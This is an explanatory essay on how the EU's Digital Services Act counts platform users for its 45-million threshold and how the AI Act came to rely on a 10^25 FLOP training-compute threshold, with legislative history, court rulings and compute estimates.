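# The EU's 45-million-user threshold for online services and its compute threshold for AI models

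## How the Digital Services Act came to count users (2020–2022)

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union laws that put their heaviest duties, including managing "systemic risk", on a small number of companies. The DSA covers online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Legislators chose to identify the companies in its top tier by their number of users, and set the threshold at 45 million people a month in the EU. For the AI Act, they chose the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

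The DSA began as the *Proposal for a Regulation on a Single Market For Digital Services* (2020), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 15 December 2020. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed the final text on 19 October 2022. The law sets duties in tiers, with basic duties for every online intermediary, more for hosting services, and more again for online platforms. An online platform stores content provided by its users and spreads it to the public at their request. This includes social networks and marketplaces but not private messaging apps. The top tier consists of very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which are services that have reached 45 million users in the EU and that the Commission has named in a formal decision called a designation.

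The AI Act followed in June 2024, and some of its rules concern general-purpose AI models. A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. It is general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into many products. The public usually uses models through services built on them, such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.) The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise.

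"Systemic risk" means different things in the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA doesn't define the term, but Article 34 lists harms to society that very large services must look for: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The AI Act defines the term in Article 3(65), which CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, compares with the DSA's list. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

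Reach, meaning how many people or businesses use a model or service, matters under both laws, though to different degrees. Palumbo (2026) argues in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the laws' two senses of "systemic" are close in practice, because both concern large-scale harm to much the same interests, but that the risks spread in different ways. A platform is systemic because of its audience, whereas a model can be systemic because of its capabilities, so its developer may fall into the stricter tier even with few customers.

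### From a visit to a designation

Under Article 3(p) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), someone becomes an "active recipient" of a platform by asking it to host something or by seeing or hearing something that it hosts and displays. One exposure in the month is enough. Nobody has to click, buy, comment or hold an account, and the law firm Allen & Overy's *The European Commission publishes guidance on DSA* notes that scrolling without logging in counts too. Businesses count as well as consumers. Recital 77, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, gives the example of traders who post offers on a marketplace. The test for search engines in Article 3(q) is a little stricter, since the person must both enter a query and see results. Owners of indexed websites do not count.

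Someone who reads a line from a forum thread in a search engine's results counts as a user of the search engine but not, on that basis alone, of the forum. Someone who opens the same service in an app and in a browser should count once "where possible", but the legislators also chose not to require providers to track individuals, so a visitor who never logs in and uses both a phone and a laptop may well be counted twice. Providers may, but need not, exclude bots if they can do so without extra tracking.

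The provider then averages its monthly figures over the past six months, so a growing service's average is always lower than its current number of active recipients. Suppose a service had 30, 35, 40, 50, 55 and 60 million active recipients in successive months. Its average is exactly 45 million, which puts it at the threshold, although it passed 45 million in the fourth month and now has 60 million.

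Article 24(2) required every online platform and search engine to publish this average by 17 February 2023 and at least every six months after that. Small firms are exempt from most of the platform rules, but the authorities can still request their numbers. Companies calculate the figure themselves. Two weeks before the first deadline, the Commission published guidance, *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Article 33(3) also lets it set a binding method of calculation. Regulators can ask a provider to explain its calculation, and they can demand more frequent figures from a service that is growing fast.

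Once the average is 45 million or more, the Commission designates the service under Article 33(4). It can rely on the published figure, on answers to its own requests or on other information, so it can designate a service even if the company publishes no figure. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider. On 25 April 2023, as Lacourt reported for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission made its first designations, of 17 platforms and two search engines. The list included Booking.com but not Airbnb, which also sells places to stay. Airbnb's *Information on average monthly active recipients in the European Union* puts its average for August 2023 to January 2024 at about 33.5 million. Zalando and Amazon, both designated that April, took the Commission to court.

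A single six-month average that reaches 45 million users is enough for designation, but the Commission ends a designation only after the service has stayed below 45 million for an uninterrupted year. A service near the threshold therefore does not gain or lose its designation with each new figure.

### Where the 45 million came from

The number is a tenth of the EU's population, which is roughly 450 million. Why a tenth, and why people at all?

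The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2020), the staff study that accompanied the proposal, explains the choice to count users. The EU had some 10,000 small and medium-sized online platforms, but millions of users gathered on a few very large ones, which had become "de facto public spaces" where businesses found customers and politicians addressed voters. Commission staff compared three packages of rules. One dealt only with illegal activity, another added transparency duties for all platforms, and the third, which they preferred, kept those duties and put further ones on the largest platforms alone. To define the largest platforms, they chose the number of users as "a direct and objective proxy" for reach and potential impact. They discarded other criteria, whether as replacements for the user count or as additions to it.

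In November 2020 the Commission's internal quality-control body reviewed a draft of the assessment and told the drafters to explain how they had arrived at 10% of the population and to outline which platforms that would cover (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2020). In the published assessment, they responded mainly by noting that the platforms above 45 million users were the ones academics and stakeholders already regarded as the riskiest, and that most of them operated across Europe. This is a sensible check on the threshold but a weaker justification for deriving it, because it leaves open whether risk changes in kind anywhere near 10% of the population. The legislators were fairly open about this in recital 76, where they call 45 million an "operational threshold" and argue more broadly that a service reaching a significant share of the population can have a disproportionate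 impact in the EU.

Oxera's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on business users* (2020), a consultancy study for the lobby group Allied for Startups, advised against rules based on platform size. It argued that they create a regulatory "cliff edge": compliance costs jump at the threshold, so a firm just below it has a reason to stop growing. The Commission's own draft estimates described the cost of reporting, data access and audits as "potentially high". But the jump is smaller than "cliff edge" suggests, because a platform approaching 45 million users already carries the duties of the lower tiers and has four months to prepare for the rest. Few start-ups are likely to get that large. The concern applies better to services with a huge audience and little money. Wikipedia, which a charity runs on donations, was among the first 17 platforms designated, as there was no turnover test to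 exempt it. Recital 86 softens the effect by tying the measures a provider must take to its economic capacity.

The legislators tied the threshold only to population. Under Article 33(2), the Commission must change it if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The new threshold is again 10% of the population, to the nearest million. A 5% rise would be about 22 million people and would raise the threshold to about 47 million. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) found an increase of only 2.7 million, about 0.6%, and the Commission left the threshold unchanged. The threshold does not adjust for changes in how people use the internet, so if the average European starts using more services, more services will cross it. By November 2025 the Commission had made 25 designations and ended one, and the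 number of designated entities had exceeded the impact assessment's estimate.

### What designation brings

The duties in the top tier come on top of everything that applies to ordinary platforms.

| Article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
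| 36 | Take special measures in a crisis, such as a war or a pandemic, if the Commission requires them |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not profile the user |
| 39 | Keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements it shows |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers whom a national authority has vetted |
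| 41 | Run a compliance unit that is independent of its business operations |
| 42 | Report on content moderation every six months, and publish its risk assessments and audit reports |

Articles 34 and 35 are the core of the list, and they give the provider considerable discretion. The company judges how severe and how probable each risk is. It might then redesign an interface, retrain a recommender system, hire moderators who know a particular language or cut off advertising revenue for certain material. The impact assessment describes these as obligations of means, "without an expectation of no-fault results", so a company can be in breach if it fails to look for a risk or respond to it reasonably, but not merely because harmful content appears. The auditor checks the work and gives a positive or negative opinion, and the Commission supervises. Under Article 74, the Commission can fine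 a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and up to 1% for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information.

### Why reach suits these harms

Most of the harms in Article 34 depend on reaching an audience. A false rumour about a polling station matters to an election in proportion to the number of voters who see it. Recital 80 describes illegal content as a significant systemic risk where it can spread "rapidly and widely", for instance through accounts with a very large following. Design choices also have a wider effect on a larger platform. When a platform with 100 million users changes what its recommender system favours, it changes what all of them see, and according to recital 79, such services generally optimise their design for a business that often runs on advertising. Since these harms depend on how many people see something, and people can see it without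 logging in, it makes sense to count exposures rather than registered accounts.

The user count is a less reliable guide to some risks. A small forum can host child sexual abuse material, and a minor marketplace can sell a dangerous toy. The DSA leaves those cases to the rules for all hosting services and platforms, under which anyone can report illegal content and the provider has to deal with the report. The user count determines only which services must look for society-wide effects, and their risk assessments must then establish what those effects are. An online encyclopaedia and a pornography site can therefore be in the same tier but have to adopt quite different remedies.

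A user count also causes a delay, because a service has no users to count until it opens to the public. This is tolerable for harms that grow with the audience, as a platform that few people visit has had little chance to affect society at large. However, the audience can grow faster than the procedure moves. The fashion retailer Shein became a platform in June 2023, when it opened its site to outside sellers in the EU. It reported 108 million active recipients in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. The Commission cites the case in its 2025 report as proof that the process is fast. But Shein then had four months' notice, so its extra duties began about half a year after it had reported an audience more than twice the threshold, and more than a year after it became a platform. Regulators can shorten the wait by demanding figures more often, but Article 33 does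 not let them designate a service before it has the users, however large the company behind it.

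## How the AI Act chose training compute over users (2023–2024)

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had neither a user threshold nor a compute threshold. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the model behind it could serve almost any purpose. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a think-tank paper from the period of the negotiations, proposed borrowing from the DSA and putting heavier duties on a few "systemically important" models. It also pointed to a practical problem in identifying them, which is that a developer knows the computing resources, data and money behind a model before release, but can count downloads or revenue only once the model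 is on the market.

The Council's position of December 2022 addressed general-purpose AI systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. In June 2023, the Parliament voted for duties on the models themselves, then called "foundation models". Negotiators had to merge the two positions in trilogues, which are closed meetings with the Commission.

### The 45 million figure in the AI Act talks

Negotiators considered using the DSA's number for AI. It appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that Spain, then chairing the Council, circulated on 17 October to prepare for a trilogue a week later. Under this plan, transparency duties would apply to all foundation models. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to assess and reduce risks, allow outside testing and undergo regular compliance checks.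 Outside testing and risk management would also apply to general-purpose AI systems "at scale", meaning products that were built on foundation models and had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

Both numbers stood in square brackets, which drafters use for points still open. The presidency gave no reason for choosing 45 million, but it had the DSA in mind, since it modelled its vetted testers on the DSA's "trusted flaggers". Unlike the DSA's monthly count, the presidency's count of registered users would have left out visitors who never signed up, and might have included people who signed up once and never came back. The presidency considered the calculation straightforward for systems that customers reach through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the provider's servers. It put off deciding on a method for systems that developers download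 and run themselves.

A provider above the user threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The presidency also considered extending the duties to smaller systems if the rules for models could not adequately address their risks.

The presidency proposed using compute to identify very capable models because no one had tools to measure capability. A model would be presumed very capable if its training used more than a certain number of FLOP. The presidency did not give the number but suggested matching it to the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. A provider could rebut the presumption, and a new AI Office could classify a model below the threshold as very capable.

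### Google's objections

Google opposed both thresholds in an October 2023 position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The company asked negotiators to drop the "at scale" tier and argued that neither the number of users nor the amount of compute shows how risky a model is.

Google pointed out that the number of users changes over time and is unknown until after release. Millions of people might use a system for trivial tasks, while a few could do great damage by using one to make decisions in a critical sector. People with bad intentions will look for a tool that suits them, whether or not it is popular. Users are also harder to count for a model than for a website, because one model may run inside many products that other companies operate. Google conceded that a known risk might become more likely to cause harm as more people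 use a system.

The company argued against relying on compute because more of it reliably yields a better model only if the design, training method and data stay the same, and developers keep changing all three. It cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B, which performed surprisingly well for their size, and models that learn from the behaviour of larger ones. It also described two hypothetical models trained with the same number of FLOP but posing different risks, because only one had carefully checked data and continuous safety testing.

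That last example is a weak objection to the presidency's plan. The presidency wanted a threshold to identify the models that needed testing, and the tests would then establish a model's safety record. Google preferred performance benchmarks, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but it acknowledged that few established ones existed and wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. Negotiators hoped to finish the law in December, so it could hardly rely on such benchmarks. Google's points about efficiency and the difficulty of counting a model's users were stronger, because they concern whether the two numbers measure what legislators wanted to measure.

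### From two presumptions to one

By mid-November several member states, including France and Germany, also opposed the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. France, Germany and Italy called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". *EU AI Act update* (2023), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November.

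The presidency's next draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November, had two numerical thresholds, and a model needed to cross only one to enter the stricter tier. The law would presume high-impact capabilities if training had used more than 10^26 FLOP. It would presume a significant impact on the EU market if the provider had made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The draft dropped the tier for systems "at scale", including its threshold of 45 million end users. A chatbot with a very large number of consumers but few business customers would therefore have entered the stricter tier only through its model's capabilities or an individual decision.

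The reach presumption fitted poorly with the rest of the draft, which defined systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. A model with modest capabilities could enter the tier because enough companies had signed up for it. The drafters also added a recital on the overlap with the DSA. If a model was built into a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules would apply, and the law would presume that the provider had met the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant risks outside the DSA's scope emerged.

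On 1 December, Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, argued for relying much more heavily on impact. It recommended that the stricter tier begin once a model had a demonstrated impact on society. It listed seven possible measures, including paying customers, downstream applications, total users and queries, but offered no threshold for any of them. It said that the number of paying customers was the only one that every provider should know directly. The other measures depended on new registration rules, cooperation with distributors or more active market surveillance.

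The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 that based the threshold on training compute rather than user numbers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal, reports that they had debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP before settling on 10^25. User numbers remained only as criteria in an annex.

| | 17 October 2023 | 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
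|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Presumption for "very capable" models, no figure | Presumption above 10^26 FLOP | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP |
| Business users | 10,000, in brackets, for systems "at scale" | 10,000 in the EU, enough alone for a presumption | 10,000 in the EU, part of one criterion for a Commission decision |
| End users | 45 million, in brackets, for systems "at scale" | Absent | A criterion with no figure |
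| How the Commission updates the compute threshold | Implementing acts | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

The legislators gave little explanation for these choices. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, the explanatory paragraph on classification, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It gives no reason for choosing 10^25 or for moving business users to the annex. One sentence still follows the November scheme, under which a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact "due to its reach". The analysis of the deal doesn't explain the lower number either. Negotiators may have dropped the reach presumption because it conflicted with a definition based on capabilities, or because it could not apply until a model had customers, but this is an inference from the drafts.

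The history of the table's last row is clearer. In November the presidency told governments that it would insist on implementing acts, which give member states more say, but might have to accept delegated acts in some cases as a concession to the Parliament. The Commission adopts a delegated act, and the Parliament or the Council can then object.

### What happens at 10^25

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs in the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also put a model in this tier, whatever its training compute, if it decides that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those.

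Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that its model will meet it. In the November draft, the two weeks began only after the model had met the requirement. According to the recital on notification, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. Companies cannot know their future number of users in the same way.

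With its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model stays in the tier.

For models below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It then weighs the criteria in Annex XIII. As artificialintelligenceact.eu sets them out, these are:

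- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or indicators such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
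- the number of registered end users

A provider does not have to notify anyone just because its model reaches 10,000 business customers or 100 million end users. Those numbers matter only if the Commission opens a case. If the Commission then designates the model, the provider can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.

The DSA is stricter with services above its threshold and has no equivalent power below it. A service with 45 million users cannot escape designation by showing that it is low-risk, and a company that disputes its designation has to go to court. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the AI Act's rebuttal resembles the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for "gatekeeper" platforms, and suggests that legislators may have allowed it because people knew so little about the systemic risks of advanced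 models. The user count also differs from the compute count because a large audience is part of how a platform does harm, so a company that has one has little left to rebut. Training compute does no direct harm but is evidence of capability, which is in turn evidence of risk, and either inference can be wrong for a particular model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the duties of a provider whose model is in the tier, in addition to those for all general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware that holds it from cyberattack. The risk duty in the November draft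 did not mention "development", and adding it fits a threshold that a model can cross before release. Unlike the DSA, Article 55 does not require a yearly independent audit. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply until a European standard replaces it.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

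### Calculating a model's training compute

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published, describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The parameter-based method needs only two facts about the model and its data:

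training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, such as words or parts of words, that the model learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

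6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the Act's threshold but well under the 10^26 in the November draft, so the compute presumption covers this model only because the threshold was lowered. By the same formula, training passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. Anyone who knew the planned size of the model and dataset could have calculated this before training began.

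DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but its design uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's figure. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

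Both results cover only the main training run. Under Recital 111, the cumulative total also includes compute used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as by generating synthetic data or fine-tuning (further training on more specific material). This extra compute could put a model over the threshold if its main training run fell just below 10^25.

### Compute as a first filter

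Heim and Koessler (2024) made the fullest case for this kind of threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute was the most suitable metric then available for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should examine, though as an initial filter rather than a measure of risk. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Developers can calculate training compute before they train or release a model, and outsiders can check it. Because very large training runs are expensive, a high threshold affects only a few well-funded companies and spares most universities and small firms.

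The most important difference between compute and user numbers is timing, because compute is one of the few things a regulator can count before anyone uses a model. The concerns behind the AI Act's rules included models that make it easier to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. One malicious user may be enough to cause such harm, so a regulator that waits for a large audience could be too late. Google's remark that a few users can do great damage is a good argument against a user threshold, but it also supports checking models before anyone uses them.

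Heim and Koessler argued that a model's training compute should trigger notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, whose results can then help regulators decide what safety measures the model needs. Because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, they said regulators should not use it alone to make that decision. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changes and to use other metrics in their reviews.

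The AI Act largely follows this pattern, since its added duties begin with evaluation and risk assessment, and Annex XIII gives the Commission criteria besides compute. But the filter's errors are corrected in different ways. A provider has a strong incentive to contest the classification if the filter catches a harmless model. If the filter misses a dangerous one, the provider must still notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, but it has to recognise those capabilities without the compute presumption. If it doesn't, the Commission or its scientific panel has to find the model.

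## Disputes over both counts (2025–2026)

The Commission designated Zalando's and Amazon's online shops in April 2023, and both companies asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decisions. Zalando argued that the Commission had counted too many people, while Amazon accepted its own count but argued that the number of users was the wrong test. Zalando lost in September 2025 and Amazon that November.

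### Which of Zalando's visitors count

Zalando sells its own stock and lets other retailers sell on its site through a "Partner Programme". It is an online platform only because of the programme, where it publishes information supplied by those retailers. The count should therefore cover the people who saw partners' listings. Zalando put that group at about 30 million a month, based on the value of the programme's sales, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). The Commission used the site's whole audience of more than 83 million.

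The court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which visitors had not seen its partners' listings, so the Commission could treat all visitors as exposed to them. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, they shared one product page with the same pictures and text, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or other details.

Sales were a poor basis for Zalando's figure because the DSA counts people who see a listing, even if they buy nothing. The court allowed the Commission to presume that 83 million people had seen partners' listings, but it did not find that they actually had, and the true number may be well below that. A shop that sells both its own goods and other sellers' now has a reason to keep separate records, since otherwise its whole audience may count.

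Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the law applied unevenly because there was no common counting method. The complaint has some merit, because the Commission had issued only guidance although it has the power to set a binding method. But a common method would help Zalando only if it could separate the two audiences.

### Amazon's case against size as a test of risk

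Amazon had published a user count above 45 million and did not contest it. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), before the General Court, it challenged Article 33(1), which ties the top-tier duties to the user count, as it applies to marketplaces. It argued mainly that the rule violated the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The court agreed that the duties interfere with this freedom, because they can be costly and force a company to reorganise, so the dispute was over whether the interference was justified.

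Amazon's first argument was about the meaning of "systemic". The company said that banks form a system because the failure of one can bring down others, but that marketplaces do not depend on each other in this way. The court replied that the DSA covers risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not the companies form a system.

Amazon also argued that the advertisements and reviews on a marketplace are mostly about products, so they pose little danger to elections or public health. The judges pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigning and misleading content, evidently because the company thinks someone might try to run such ads. Amazon accepted that sellers could offer illegal goods on marketplaces, but thought this more likely on small ones, because large ones have a reputation to protect. It added that dangerous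 products do not spread faster on a large platform. The court found no evidence for that claim and noted that a larger audience means more people can buy them.

Size can be a reasonable guide to total harm even if Amazon is right that large companies, with reputations to protect, are more careful. If a large marketplace has a tenth of a small one's rate of dangerous sales but a hundred times as many customers, it is safer for each shopper but does ten times as much harm in total.

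Amazon's best argument was that legislators could have assessed each platform's actual effects, or let a company rebut a presumption, as the Digital Markets Act does. Amazon said the extra work would have been manageable because so few platforms are large enough. The court answered that neither Amazon nor the trade association supporting it disputed that such a process would take longer and cost the Commission more, and that this would delay the duties. That is enough to make the rule lawful, but not to show that it is the best one. With about 25 designations in total, the Commission could probably have managed individual assessments, but large companies could also have used them to postpone their duties for years.

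The outcome depended heavily on the standard of review. Where legislators make complex political and economic choices, EU judges overturn a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The court held that legislators had made no manifest error in thinking that marketplaces with 45 million users may pose systemic risks. It did not have to decide how large Amazon's own risks are, or whether 45 million is a better number than 30 or 60 million. Scholars were still debating the judgment's reach in May 2026, when Stanescu (2026) replied in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* to the DSA Observatory, a research project that had criticized his work on systemic risk.

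Amazon told European Newsroom that it intended to appeal. An appeal to the Court of Justice can raise only points of law and does not by itself suspend a designation. There was no sign of a final ruling in either case by December 2026.

### What goes into the compute total

The difficulty in counting training compute is deciding which calculations to include, since the developer usually holds all the records. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, as under the Act, all compute used to improve a model before release counts, including compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts unless that data is publicly available. Testing a finished model and answering users' requests do not count.

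The guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the Act's threshold for a whole model, so very few companies will reach it. The rule spares thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents or customers. But compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. For example, a company can remove a model's trained refusal of harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

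Later training can also add a good deal of ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The article does not give the compute used to achieve those gains, so the scores do not show that a modification below the one-third threshold would have been enough to produce them.

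### How many models have crossed 10^25

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models whose developers probably used at least 10^25 FLOP to train them. It names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the number by December 2026 is almost certainly higher.

Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25, so the model's actual compute could be below the 10^25 threshold.

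Inflection-2.5 is a borderline case. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. But it outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the developer had reported 10^25 FLOP. Epoch assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute and put it on the list. A more efficient training method would explain the scores equally well, and in that case Inflection-2.5 would belong below the threshold.

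The list is also not a register of models in the AI Act's stricter tier. It includes one model that Meta was still training, and it does not count later versions built on the same training run.

Forecasters expected the number of models above the compute thresholds to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) examined a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first model in Epoch's data to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch's median forecast was about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

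A tier of two or three hundred models conflicts with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, since that many models cannot all be close to the most advanced. As the leading models improve, the 10^25 FLOP threshold includes more models that are well behind them. Each time a provider argues that its model does not belong in the tier, both the provider and the Commission have more work to do.

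### Efficiency and the models below the threshold

Better training methods cause the opposite error. They let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a model below the threshold can be as capable as an earlier one above it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They took 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models and fitted a statistical model that places all the models on a single scale of capability. They then related a model's position on that scale, C, to its training compute, F:

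C = k × log F + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains from more compute while keeping the same training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises, a developer needs less compute to reach the same C. The reduction over a year is exp(Δb / k), where Δb is the year's rise in b. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and Δb at 0.297 from models at the frontier:

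exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later, or a sixth of the threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is hard to estimate precisely. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly reduction, and the Llama 3.1 family implies a twentyfold one. Across the families, the plausible range is from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

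| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no change) | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 50× (top of the range) | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

The second column of results assumes a constant rate, and Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether the rate is the same for small and large training runs.

Whether the Act misses something important depends on which models fall below its compute threshold. A small model that matches the best of two years ago may no longer have "high-impact capabilities", since the law compares it with today's best. This comparison makes sense if the concern is new and poorly understood abilities, but less sense for a fixed danger such as help with making a weapon, which does not become safer because a newer model is better at it. A model that matched today's best with less than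 10^25 FLOP would be a clearer failure.

Evidence from late 2026 shows that advancing the frontier does not always require enormous training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment there that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more.

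The disclosure shows that if negotiators had kept the 10^26 threshold in the Council's draft of November 2023, the presumption would not have covered most of the year's Claude models, and the Commission would have had to find and designate them one by one. It does not establish that any leading Claude model is below 10^25.

### ESM3, a biology model

ESM3 is a model for designing proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should put the model in the stricter tier, although its training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Epoch's search found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP, so the compute presumption does not currently cover any model in this field.

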